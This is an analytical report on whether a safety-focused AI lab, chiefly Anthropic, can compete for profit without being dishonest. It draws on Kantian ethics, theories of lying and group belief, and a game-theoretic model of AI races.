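# Can a safety-focused AI lab also compete for profit without being dishonest?

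## The question and the companies it concerns

A safety-focused lab is a company that develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and says that reducing AI's dangers is a main reason it exists. The one people argue about most is Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. In an October 2026 filing with the US securities regulator, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It went public in November and ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Anthropic therefore makes its money by selling a technology that it warns could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

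This report asks whether an AI company that competes for profit can honestly say it puts safety first. People usually have more than one reason for what they do, so a company can want to make money and still be sincere when it says it worries about AI. But a company that profits from looking careful has a reason to call itself careful whether or not it is, and outsiders can't observe its motives directly.

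### Where the two main companies came from

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab. It added a for-profit arm in 2019, and by summer 2023 it had raised over $11 billion, most of it from Microsoft, as Vox reported that year in a profile of Anthropic.

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior posts, before they started the company in 2021. They say they left because they wanted a company that put safety first from the beginning. They had also done much to start the AI race that worried them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that members of the founding team developed "scaling laws", which show that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and then led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT.

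Amodei told Kahn (2025) that Anthropic's founders had no idea at first how they would make money. Two years after the founding, investors valued the company at $4.1 billion. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described it as one of three American companies that might list that year at over $1 trillion, and put it ahead of the other two, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI. In November 2026, Anthropic's market value was more than four hundred times the $4.1 billion figure.

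Two legal devices are meant to keep financial interests from overriding safety at Anthropic. One is its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. PBC status gives directors some protection if shareholders sue them for failing to maximise profit. It allows them to favour safety but does not specify how much weight to give it. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, told Vox that for investors who cared only about returns, "we just might not be the right company for them to invest in".

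The other device is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small body of trustees who own no stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. In the design that Vox described in 2023, the trust holds a special class of stock that it cannot sell and that pays no dividends, the trustees choose their own successors, and the trust would eventually elect three of five directors. In 2026 it still had the right to elect a majority of the board. However, the seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary company matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) lists among the "murkier aspects" of the arrangement what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety. The AI blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, that the founders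 and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the LTBT can check the founders only if employees do not side with them.

### Why a lab founded for safety sells anything

A university department can study AI safety without selling anything. Anthropic's founders had three reasons for thinking that this would not be enough.

They wanted to study the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time (the word also covers the companies that build them). *Core views on AI safety* explains why smaller models were not enough. The most serious dangers may only appear in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods only work on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from another model's feedback, which is based on written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. The company also expected that if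 future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models".

This shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not necessarily that they need to build them. Anthropic argues in a footnote that ordinary customer access to another company's model does not allow deeper work, such as examining the model's internal workings or retraining it. That was a fair point in 2023, but it is a bit weaker now that Amodei himself wants every frontier company to take in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. A lab that can give outsiders such access for testing could presumably give it for research too, though they would still depend on the goodwill of the company that owned the model.

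In 2023 Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years. In 2025 its computing alone cost $7.3 billion against revenue of $4.6 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes, and in the first half of 2026 it spent nearly $9 billion more on computing and infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times puts its total future commitments for chips and data centres at roughly $500 billion, which Anthropic must pay whether it uses the capacity or not. Donations seem unlikely to cover this. *The Checklist*, an account of Anthropic's safety plans written from inside the company, treats a shortage of computing power as a threat to the safety work. On this reasoning revenue is a means to safety, but a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars also has to keep selling to meet its obligations.

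The third and last reason is influence. Legislators and rivals pay more attention to a company that matters in the market. CA23 (2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" in a long critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, but still grants that commercial success is extremely useful for shaping policy. Amodei has built Anthropic's main public defence on this reason.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He says this means competing at the frontier in a way that leads rivals to copy the company's safety practices, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He says this can happen in several ways. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract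 good staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Customers and the press sometimes apply similar pressure.

Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Other companies and countries will build powerful AI whether or not this lab does (empirical).
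2. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends heavily on how its developers build it (empirical).
3. A lab can stay at or near the frontier and go on being careful (empirical).
4. A careful lab in that position changes what its rivals and legislators do (empirical).
5. The danger it removes in this way is greater than the danger it adds by speeding up the field (empirical, and very hard to measure).
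6. A company may do dangerous work if the total danger is lower as a result (moral).

If all six hold, a person who cares only about safety should want the lab to exist and to do well commercially. This matters for the question of honesty because a sincere lab and a greedy one would then do many of the same things, such as raising money and signing up customers, and an observer could infer very little about motive from those acts alone.

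The premise that others would build powerful AI anyway looks sound today, since several companies and at least two countries are competing to build it. But Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, blames the companies for this race. He says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that they spent years stalling regulation and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". If he is right, the labs are treating as inevitable a race they helped to create.

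The claim that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices has some support. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable, and Time's *Inside Anthropic* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies. That sequence fits imitation, but it also fits three companies responding to the same worried public and the same governments. Amodei's story about recruits is better evidence of a mechanism, though he is describing his own strategy. CA23, who has no wish to flatter the company, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

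A more damaging objection is that even if the copying happens, it may not be enough. *Don't rely on a race to the top* distinguishes pressure to be safer from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. It calls the second task, getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices, the "adoption problem". If a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, raising the standards of most developers leaves much of the danger in place. Some improvement is still better than none, so this does not refute the race to the top, but the strategy is not enough without legislation, which Amodei's own essay goes on to propose.

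The answer then depends on whether the lab does more good by example than harm by acceleration. Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" here, since a leader has more influence on other labs but being ahead also speeds up the field. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying in October 2026 that the strategy only works at the frontier. The post itself, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, makes the milder claim that the forces are "hugely more effective" there, and a footnote to the November essay says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. The difference matters a great deal, because a lab could drop back somewhat and keep part of its influence if influence fades gradually, but slowing down would defeat the whole strategy if only the leader has any. The 2023 research argument required even less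 of a lead, only that safety researchers should not fall far behind.

No one can know how the years since 2021 would have gone without Anthropic, so whether it has done more to set an example or to speed up AI development remains a judgement. Reasonable people can honestly get it wrong in either direction. Someone who accepts all the other premises can still dispute the moral one, because the people who would suffer from a mistake never agreed to the risk. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

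### Five different charges

Critics of safety-focused labs often conflate several accusations, any of which could be called "hypocrisy." There are at least five, and each needs different evidence.

The bluntest charge is that the lab does not believe its own warnings. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge when he accused an Anthropic co-founder of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. An interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations put a version of it to Amodei as the cynic's view that "this is all marketing". If the charge is true, the company is lying in the strict sense, because it says what it believes to be false so that others will believe it.

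A lab could also believe its warnings but misdescribe what it does about them. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, from thezvi, complains that Anthropic's policy team seems to have protected its business interests "at the expense of safety considerations". Whether that is dishonest depends on what the company had told people about its priorities, and its statements have varied. In a 2024 interview that Futurism quoted at length, Amodei said he thought of Anthropic "less as an AI safety company" and more as a company focused on public benefit. On the day its shares began trading, he promised to pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. That promise is a priority claim, meaning a statement that one aim prevails over another when the two conflict. The 2024 remark is hardly a priority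 claim, so a critic who accuses the company of misstating its priorities has to say which statement its conduct contradicted.

Broken promises are easier to document. In March 2026, after Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause from its RSP, Tegmark told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He said Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had always talked "such a big game about safety". A broken promise was a lie only if the company never meant to keep it. If the company meant it, then changed its mind and said so, it was unreliable, though it may have had a good excuse. A company that kept taking credit for a promise it had dropped would be misleading people, even if each of its sentences was true.

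Self-deception, which means coming to believe what suits one's interests through biased handling of the evidence, is harder to establish. Vox came close to making this charge in 2023, when it observed that the story about needing billions of dollars for safety research could look "more than a little self-serving" and that delusions in this area could do great harm. The reason for suspicion, according to Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the *Core views* essay, is that the essay never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders or staff, although all of them face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". The Week's *Anthropic*, a round-up of press comment, suggests how such a belief might feel to those who hold it. It quotes a former employee as saying that many of the staff think it "responsible" for the firm to acquire more power, because they believe they are building AI for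 everyone's benefit. People who deceive themselves in this way aren't lying, but they may be at fault for how they reached their beliefs, so self-deception is a borderline case of dishonesty.

The remaining charge is that the lab is sincere but should not be building AI at all. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed in a debate that Anthropic's employees are truly worried, but argued that by building AI they make it acceptable for anybody to build it. That argument alone is a charge of bad judgement or bad ethics, not dishonesty, but the two are easily mixed up, and Shapira also called the company's mission hypocritical.

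Some of these accusations contradict each other. A lab that has never believed in the danger cannot also be sincerely mistaken about how to address it, so a critic who makes both charges weakens each. But a company could misstate its priorities, break its promises and deceive itself all at once, and these charges could be true of some of its people and not others.

On the other side, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of weighing what he called "corporate BS" and judged that Amodei and his colleagues "aren't faking it". He did not suggest that they are indifferent to money, and the company does not claim to be. On the day of the share sale, Daniela Amodei openly acknowledged mixed motives, saying that the founders want both "incredible economic value" and things that are good for people, and that they chose the PBC form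 because it obliges them to balance the two. Albergotti and Shapira agree that the people at Anthropic mean what they say about the danger, but disagree about whether that sincerity excuses building the technology.

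## Conceptual analysis: mixed motives, priority and honesty

Immanuel Kant wrote about a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers. The shopkeeper may deal fairly because it is right, or because he would lose business to other shops if he cheated. His customers can't tell which, since he charges them the same either way. Anyone who watches an AI lab test a model has the same trouble identifying the lab's motive, since testing protects the public but also reassures the banks and hospitals that might buy the model.

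Kant thought a shopkeeper's reason for being honest mattered because one who is honest for the money will be honest only while honesty is profitable. It might stop being profitable, for example, if the shopkeeper corners the market and her customers can't buy elsewhere (Simmons, 1989, *Kant on Moral Worth*).

### The shopkeeper's motives

Philosophers call an act "overdetermined" when a person has two motives for it and either alone would have been enough. Kant seems to say that an act has moral worth only if duty alone moves the person, which would deny moral worth to nearly everything anyone does. His view also seems to imply that helping a friend resentfully is better than helping gladly. The poet Friedrich Schiller joked that a good Kantian should first learn to despise his friends. Later philosophers have tried to defend Kant against this objection by working out what role a moral motive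 must play when a person has other motives too.

Richard Henson answered that the moral motive must be strong enough to have produced the act by itself, even if another motive would also have done so. He called this the "fitness report" model (Nicol, 2000, *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*). He contrasted it with a "battle citation" model, on which people earn credit for doing right only when their other motives are indifferent or opposed.

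Barbara Herman thought that a moral motive must not only be strong enough to make a person do the right thing, but also make it no accident that they do. Course notes on her work from Pomona College retell her example of a kind man who sees somebody struggling with a heavy box and helps, though the box is full of art stolen from a museum. His kindness usually leads him to do the right thing, but here it led him to help move stolen goods. Herman thought duty mostly works as a "limiting condition". For example, someone buying a car may want to save money. That isn't why they want a car, but it rules out an expensive one that is no better than a cheap one. Similarly, a decent person does most things for ordinary reasons, but first asks whether they would be wrong, and doesn't do them if so.

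This fits a company rather well. A lab could build and sell products mainly for profit, and on most days its concern for safety might not change what it did. Safety could still have priority, as long as the lab would actually stop a dangerous release.

Simmons points out that a shopkeeper's moral motive may be sufficient to keep her honest when profit gives her no reason either way, yet fail to do so when cheating pays. Her rule would then be "I shall always act honestly, except when the profit motive says not to". On Simmons' reading of Kant, good and bad people have the same two incentives, duty and self-interest, but differ in which one they make the condition of acting on the other. He thinks Henson and Herman both go wrong by treating the two motives as competing forces, with the stronger one determining what the person does. For Kant, the good person has adopted a rule that keeps self-interest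 from competing with duty.

Whoever is right about Kant, there are three different things to ask about a lab's concern for safety. Take a lab that spends heavily on testing:

- The concern is *present* if people there care about safety at all, even if the lab would cut the tests once customers stopped asking for them.
- It is *sufficient* if the lab would run the tests even when customers didn't care.
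- It *prevails* if the lab would run them even when customers hated the wait and took their business elsewhere.

Companies make public claims of all three strengths. "We care about safety" is true if the concern is present. "We would do this even if it earned us nothing" is true only if the concern is sufficient on its own. "Safety comes before profit" is true only if the concern prevails when the two conflict. A lab can therefore care about safety and still make a false claim about it, by claiming more than its concern supports. Good conduct that is also profitable is weak evidence for either of the stronger claims.

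Scholars still argue about whether a person with two motives can act from only one of them. *Kant on duty in the groundwork* (2012) reports that Noa Latham thinks this makes no sense, so that on Kant's view only a person whose sole motive is duty earns moral credit. The paper argues against Latham that duty can determine an act even when other motives are present. Nicol thinks Herman solves only the easier problem, because Herman can give full credit to a shopkeeper who feels the pull of profit but doesn't act on it, but not to one who is fair partly for profit.

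This matters less for honesty than for moral credit. If Latham is right, a lab that profits from its testing and wants the profit can't truthfully say that it tests purely for the public's sake. But it could still truthfully say that it would put safety ahead of profit if the two conflicted, which is all a priority claim means. A lab can also be sincere without disliking money. Simmons finds nothing in Kant that requires people to remove inclinations that happen to agree with their duty, and critics who distrust safety work simply because it is profitable are asking for the grim virtue that Schiller mocked.

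### Money as a means and money as an end

Anthropic's founders defended commerce mainly as a means to safety research. Someone who wants money only as a means to safety would give it up once it stopped serving safety, unlike someone who wants it as a separate end. Daniela Amodei seemed to describe two ends when she acknowledged the founders' mixed motives. Having two ends and saying so is not dishonest.

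However, a means can turn into an end. A miser, for example, first wants money for what it can buy and later wants it for its own sake. In a company this can happen without anyone changing their mind. The lab raises money for research from investors who want a return for its own sake. It hires salespeople whose job is to hit revenue targets, whether or not the revenue still helps with safety. It signs chip contracts that it must pay regardless of what it later learns about the danger. After a few years, most of the company may be working for profit as an end, while the founders still sincerely describe it as a means.

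One way to tell whether a company treats revenue as a means to safety is to ask whether anyone with authority still checks that the next billion dollars would make AI safer, and whether the company would act differently if they wouldn't. If nobody checks, the company isn't treating revenue as a means, even if its founders describe it that way.

### A delay in invented numbers

Suppose a lab has a model ready for release. A delay would cost the lab $2 billion and cut the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.6%. (All numbers in this example are invented except Anthropic's market value.) Whether the lab should wait depends on the rule it follows.

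Suppose a model's chance of causing a serious accident is between 0.7% and 1.5%, and more testing would lower it to 0.6%. A lab that gives safety strict priority over profit will wait, because it treats any reduction in danger as worth more than any amount of money. But more testing nearly always removes a little more risk, so a lab that followed this rule to the letter would never release anything. A workable rule needs a threshold. If the lab's limit is 0.7%, it waits for the tests and then releases the model. If its limit is 1.5%, it releases the model today and can still say that it releases nothing unsafe for the sake of money. A lab that says "safety comes first" therefore tells people rather little unless it also states how much risk it accepts.

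A lab that weighs safety against money has to put a dollar value on the harm an accident would cause. The delay costs $2 billion and lowers the risk of an accident by 0.4 percentage points, so the lab waits if it values the harm at more than $500 billion. At $1 trillion, the reduction in risk is worth $4 billion and the lab waits, while at $100 billion it is worth only $400 million and the lab releases.

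Whether a delay shows that the lab puts safety first depends on whose losses the lab counts. If a serious accident would destroy a company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, then a 0.4-percentage-point cut in the risk is worth $7 billion to its shareholders, so a lab that cared only about its share price would also wait. It would be like the shopkeeper in a competitive town. An observer could not conclude from the delay that the lab puts safety first, or even that it cares about the public.

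Suppose a lab gives safety priority, and so delays its release, only while no rival is ahead. This rule resembles the shopkeeper's promise to be honest except when dishonesty is more profitable, but the reason for the exception matters. The lab may just want to keep its customers, or it may think that they would move to a careless rival and that this would raise the risk from the rival's model by 0.5 points. The delay would then remove 0.4 points of danger but add 0.5, so even a lab that gave strict priority to the safety of the whole world would release the model. That argument is respectable, but the people who estimate the 0.5 stand to lose $2 billion if the figure comes out at 0.3.

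"Safety comes first" is true of the strict lab, though if that priority depends on a threshold, the claim is only as informative as the threshold. It is false of the lab that weighs safety against profit, even when that lab decides to delay, because enough money would have changed its decision. Such a lab could truthfully say that it gives safety great weight. The third lab is telling the truth only if it adds the condition about rivals. Leaving it out misleads the public about the case they most need to know about, since there usually are rivals and some of them are usually ahead. The claim is still true without the condition if the lab can show that waiting would make the world more dangerous, because the lab is then still putting safety first.

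Anthropic's legal form requires its directors to balance profit against a public benefit, so it doesn't by itself give the public benefit strict priority. That would require some further rule or practice.

### Lying, misleading and not caring

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as saying what one believes to be false in order to be believed. This definition depends on what the speaker believes, so a lab that calls its model safe and believes it has not lied, even if the model turns out to be unsafe.

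A person can also lie by saying something true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to protect a comrade by telling his guards that the man is hiding in a cemetery, which the prisoner believes is false. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Similarly, an executive who privately thought that warnings about AI were nonsense, but issued them to win favourable regulation, would be lying even if the warnings later proved correct. David Sacks's charge against Anthropic is therefore about what its leaders believe, and finding out how dangerous AI is would not settle it.

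People can also deceive without saying anything false. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with Valentino the night before. Hearers assume that an answer is relevant to the question and infer the speaker's meaning from that, so John wrongly concludes that Mary hasn't seen Valentino. The philosopher Paul Grice called what a speaker conveys indirectly like this an "implicature".

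A lab might mislead the public with a true statement. Suppose it announces, "We held our new model back for two months and used the time for safety testing." It did, but the reason for the delay was a shortage of chips. Almost everyone will conclude that the lab delayed in order to test. Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, classes such statements as attempts to mislead, not lies, although others, such as Jörg Meibauer, would call them lies as well. The public ends up with the same false belief either way, but the distinction affects what a critic has to prove. A critic who accuses the lab of lying needs evidence of what its people believed, while one who accuses it of misleading the public needs to show that its words gave a false impression. Showing that every sentence in a press release was accurate answers only the charge of lying.

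Silence is harder to judge. On the traditional definition, nobody can lie by saying nothing, but some philosophers think people can deceive this way. The encyclopedia's example is someone who knows that their company forced out its chief executive for mismanaging funds, but lets a newspaper's readers believe he resigned for health reasons. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in the University of Arkansas' *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, also counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

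Keeping someone ignorant is not obviously the same as deceiving them. If I hide the page of your newspaper that reports a distant earthquake, you have no false belief about the earthquake, because you have no belief about it. A lab can likewise keep its training methods secret without deceiving anyone. But if it published its models' good test results and held back the bad ones, readers would naturally conclude that the models were better than they are, and the lab would be responsible for that conclusion.

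A company can excuse "safety is our top priority" as a stock phrase that nobody takes literally only if it thinks its audience hears it that way. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", for example, deceives nobody when both understand that she doesn't want company. Anthropic could hardly think its audience hears a polite formula, since Dario Amodei himself describes recruits who choose the company over its rivals because of particular safety practices.

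Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what people say when they don't care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to depart from it, whereas a bullshitter only wants his words to serve some purpose. In an example from the encyclopedia, Michael persuades Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea what condition it is in, and it happens to be dangerous. Several philosophers hold that he deceived her, even though he said nothing that he believed to be false.

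In a large company, unexamined claims about safety may be a more realistic worry than outright lies. A marketing team could put "safety comes first" on a website because customers like it, and executives could approve it because it sounds right, without anyone lying or asking which release the company would cancel to put safety first.

Self-deceived people, unlike bullshitters, care about the truth. Hormio's *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (2022) describes how organisations deceive themselves into convenient beliefs. They can ask a consultant to report on a conveniently narrow question, or decide before a meeting to consider only evidence that supports the conclusion they want. Strong biases can also lead them to do this half-consciously, and experiments on self-serving judgement are evidence about how common that is.

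### Promises that lapse

A promise concerns the future, so it is not true or false in the way that a report about last year is. But it implies that the speaker means to keep it, and that claim can be false. A broken promise was therefore a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it.

Simmons makes the same point about the shopkeeper. If she is committed to honesty today but becomes corrupt next year, once she has a monopoly, today's honesty was still real. He admits that this leaves open how to tell her apart from someone who was insincere, self-deceived or exaggerating all along. The broken promise isn't enough to tell them apart, since all of them eventually break their promises. Evidence from the time of the promise is more useful. A lab that meant to keep its promise to pause would probably have put someone in charge of carrying it out, set aside money, and written down what would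 trigger the pause. Its leaders' private messages would match its public statements.

A lab can also mislead people with a promise that its leaders sincerely mean. Suppose they promise to pause if a model becomes too dangerous, and each of them silently adds "unless a rival is about to overtake us". They intend to keep the promise with that exception, but the public has heard it without one. If a rival is later about to overtake them and the lab carries on, its leaders may feel that they have broken no promise and have no change of mind to announce. But they misled people when they made the promise, because they left out an exception that their listeners would have wanted to hear about.

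Quietly dropping a sincere promise is worse than an ordinary failure to correct someone's mistake, because customers and staff keep relying on a belief that the lab itself created.

### What a company believes

This report has so far treated a lab as one person who believes, intends and promises things, but a large AI company employs thousands of people who disagree. Some came to reduce the danger from AI, others came for the salary, and some think the danger is exaggerated. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that groups can still lie. Writing for Oxford University Press, she says they do so quite often, and that a lying group must at least state something it believes to be false. Her main example is the tobacco company Philip Morris, which knew of massive evidence that smoking was dangerous and told the public otherwise.

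On one popular account, a company believes something when its members agree to accept it as the company's position. Lackey objects that this makes honesty far too easy. On this account, the board of Philip Morris could have voted to accept that cigarettes were safe, and the company would then have believed it and no longer been lying when it said so. Dunn calls the objection "compelling and effective" in *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of Lackey's book of the same name.

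On Lackey's account, a company believes something when enough of its "operative" members, the people with authority over the matter, believe it and their reasons fit together reasonably well. She treats speaking differently, because people can authorise a spokesperson to speak, and even lie, for them, but can't authorise anyone to believe things for them. So a company can lie through a spokesperson even when no individual in it is lying.

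The requirement that reasons fit together matters for safety-focused labs. Lackey imagines an academic department that unanimously wants to hire the same candidate. Half of its members think she is the best researcher and teacher, while the other half think she is the worst and want to wreck the department. There is no good answer to whether new evidence that she was excellent would support or undermine the department's belief, so Lackey doubts that the department has a single belief at all. Similarly, everyone at a lab might agree that the company should grow, half of them because growth serves safety and half because it makes them rich. If growth turned out to be making AI more dangerous, only the first half would lose their reason for wanting it.

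Dunn thinks this argument goes too far. A group of security advisers might agree that a foreign country is stable, some because its economy is doing well and others because its politics are calm. Their reasons differ and call for different contingency plans, but surely the group still believes that the country is stable. If different reasons ruled out a group belief, few groups would believe anything. A lab with mixed motives looks more like the advisers than the saboteurs, because wanting safety and wanting money are compatible most of the time. The lab can have a shared belief that it should grow, but it may lack a shared view of when it should stop growing, which is what a priority claim is about.

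Groups can also seem hypocritical when every member is consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who have written on how groups form judgements, call attention to the "discursive dilemma", in which sensible individual votes add up to an inconsistent group position. Dunn describes three workers who must decide whether to give up some pay for new safety equipment. Each will agree only if there is a serious danger, the equipment would work and the loss of pay is bearable. The votes might go like this:

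| | Serious danger? | Equipment works? | Loss bearable? | Give up the pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second worker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third worker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for buying the equipment, yet all three vote against buying it. A lab's board could likewise announce in good faith that the danger is serious, that a delay would reduce it and that the company can afford one, and then vote unanimously to release. Outsiders would wrongly suspect that the board had never believed its own warnings. The board should still notice and explain the mismatch.

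Harder cases arise when the people who speak for an organisation disagree with its experts. In 2019 the new head of the United States Environmental Protection Agency said that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had been writing the opposite for years. Hormio argues that the agency lied even if he believed what he said. She makes the same argument about a hypothetical fossil-fuel company whose scientists confirm in an internal report that climate science is reliable. Its directors sincerely think the science is a socialist plot, and they run an advertisement calling it unreliable. The scientists are the operative members on questions of science, so the company knows through them that the science is reliable, and its advertisement contradicts that knowledge.

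On Hormio's account, an organisation can't honestly contradict what it has said before, or what its relevant experts know, unless it can give a coherent reason. It must also form its positions in good faith from the best evidence it can get. She allows for honest mistakes, muddle in young organisations that haven't settled their aims, and changes of mind. New evidence can justify a change of position, even market research showing that competitors are making a lot of money. So a lab could honestly drop a safety commitment for commercial reasons, as long as it gave those reasons.

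It seems a stretch to call a statement a lie when everyone who approved it believed it. Most people think a liar has to know, on some level, that he is lying, and "reckless" might be a better word for Hormio's directors. But her main point still holds. A chief executive can't make a company's statement honest just by believing it. If a lab's safety team has reported that a model is dangerous and the chief executive sincerely announces that it is safe, he isn't lying, but his sincerity doesn't clear the company of deceiving the public. The same goes for claims about priorities, except that the people who know whether they are true are the ones who decide on releases. If those people routinely trade safety against revenue, "safety comes first" misdescribes the company, even if its founder sincerely believes it.

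Hormio adds that the case would be different if the oil company in her example had admitted that the science was sound and argued that the economy came first. That argument might be bad, but it would not be a lie. The same is true of a lab that says AI may be catastrophic and builds it anyway.

### Five questions

These distinctions lead to five questions that anyone can put to any lab:

1. Does the lab disclose its other motives? It may want money, influence or scientific glory, so long as it doesn't present itself as wanting only safety.
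2. Is its priority claim true in conflicts? Cases in which safety also paid don't count for much.
3. Did it mean its promises when it made them, and does it announce changes? A promise with a secret exception fails, and so does one that the lab drops without telling anybody.
4. Do different audiences hear the same account? A lab may stress revenue to investors and risk to legislators, but the two accounts must be compatible, and a legislator who read the investors' version should not feel tricked.
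5. Does it correct false impressions, especially flattering ones that its own words created?

One objection to asking about a lab's motives is that it seems pointless if every act fits every motive. A lab that releases a model quickly can say that the revenue pays for safety research, and if it releases the model slowly, it can say that it is being careful. Its critics can attribute the quick release to greed and the slow one to marketing.

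The objection is a good one against inferring a lab's motives from a single decision. It is weaker against the five questions, because most of them concern things that outsiders can check without knowing what the chief executive secretly wants. For example, investors and legislators can compare what the lab told each of them, and a journalist can find out whether and when the lab announced a change to its policy.

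The question about conflicts is the easiest to evade, because a lab that treats revenue as a means to safety can deny that the two ever conflict. In the delay example, it could say that the $2 billion would have paid for research that removed more than 0.4 points of risk, which might be true. The best protection is to make the lab commit to a written rule beforehand. If it says in January that it won't release any model with more than a 0.7% chance of a serious accident, it will have trouble explaining in June why 1% was acceptable. It could still revise the threshold or fudge the estimate, but it would have to do so where people could see it.

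The questions don't solve the problem of self-deceived leaders. Such leaders could disclose their interest in money, tell every audience the same thing and announce each change of policy with a sincere explanation, yet every explanation could happen to favour the company. One such explanation means little, but a long run of them, all supporting decisions that raise revenue, would be good reason to doubt the leaders' judgement, even if nobody had lied.

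A lab could also satisfy all five questions by claiming very little. It could say openly that it weighs safety against revenue and sometimes chooses revenue, and still be dangerous.

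## Theory of firms: what competition does to a sincere lab

A lab whose leaders sincerely want to put safety first must still raise money and keep customers, and some of its rivals may be willing to release models that it would hold back. Economists and sociologists have studied how such pressure affects organisations, and many of their explanations for bad conduct don't require anyone to be greedy or dishonest.

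### A race between two labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precaution slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

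A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how skilled either of them is. If both start with complete precaution, each wins half the time. A lab that lowers its precaution by 0.01 raises its chance of winning to about 51%. Since winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, it gains about 0.01. The cut also creates a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases the lab would have won anyway, but that expected loss is only 0.005, so the lab makes the cut. The other lab reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until their precaution reaches 0.5. The winner's AI then fails half the time, so winning is worth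 only half as much, and a lab would gain no more from another small cut than it would lose.

Racing has made both labs worse off. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and each lab's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

With n teams, the level of precaution at which nobody wants to change is s = μ/(en), or 1 if that comes to more than 1. Extra rivals make things worse because each team becomes less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness. With μ = 1, the formula gives these results:

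| Labs | Enmity | Precaution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

A higher μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. If μ were 2, even two labs with maximum enmity would take complete precautions.

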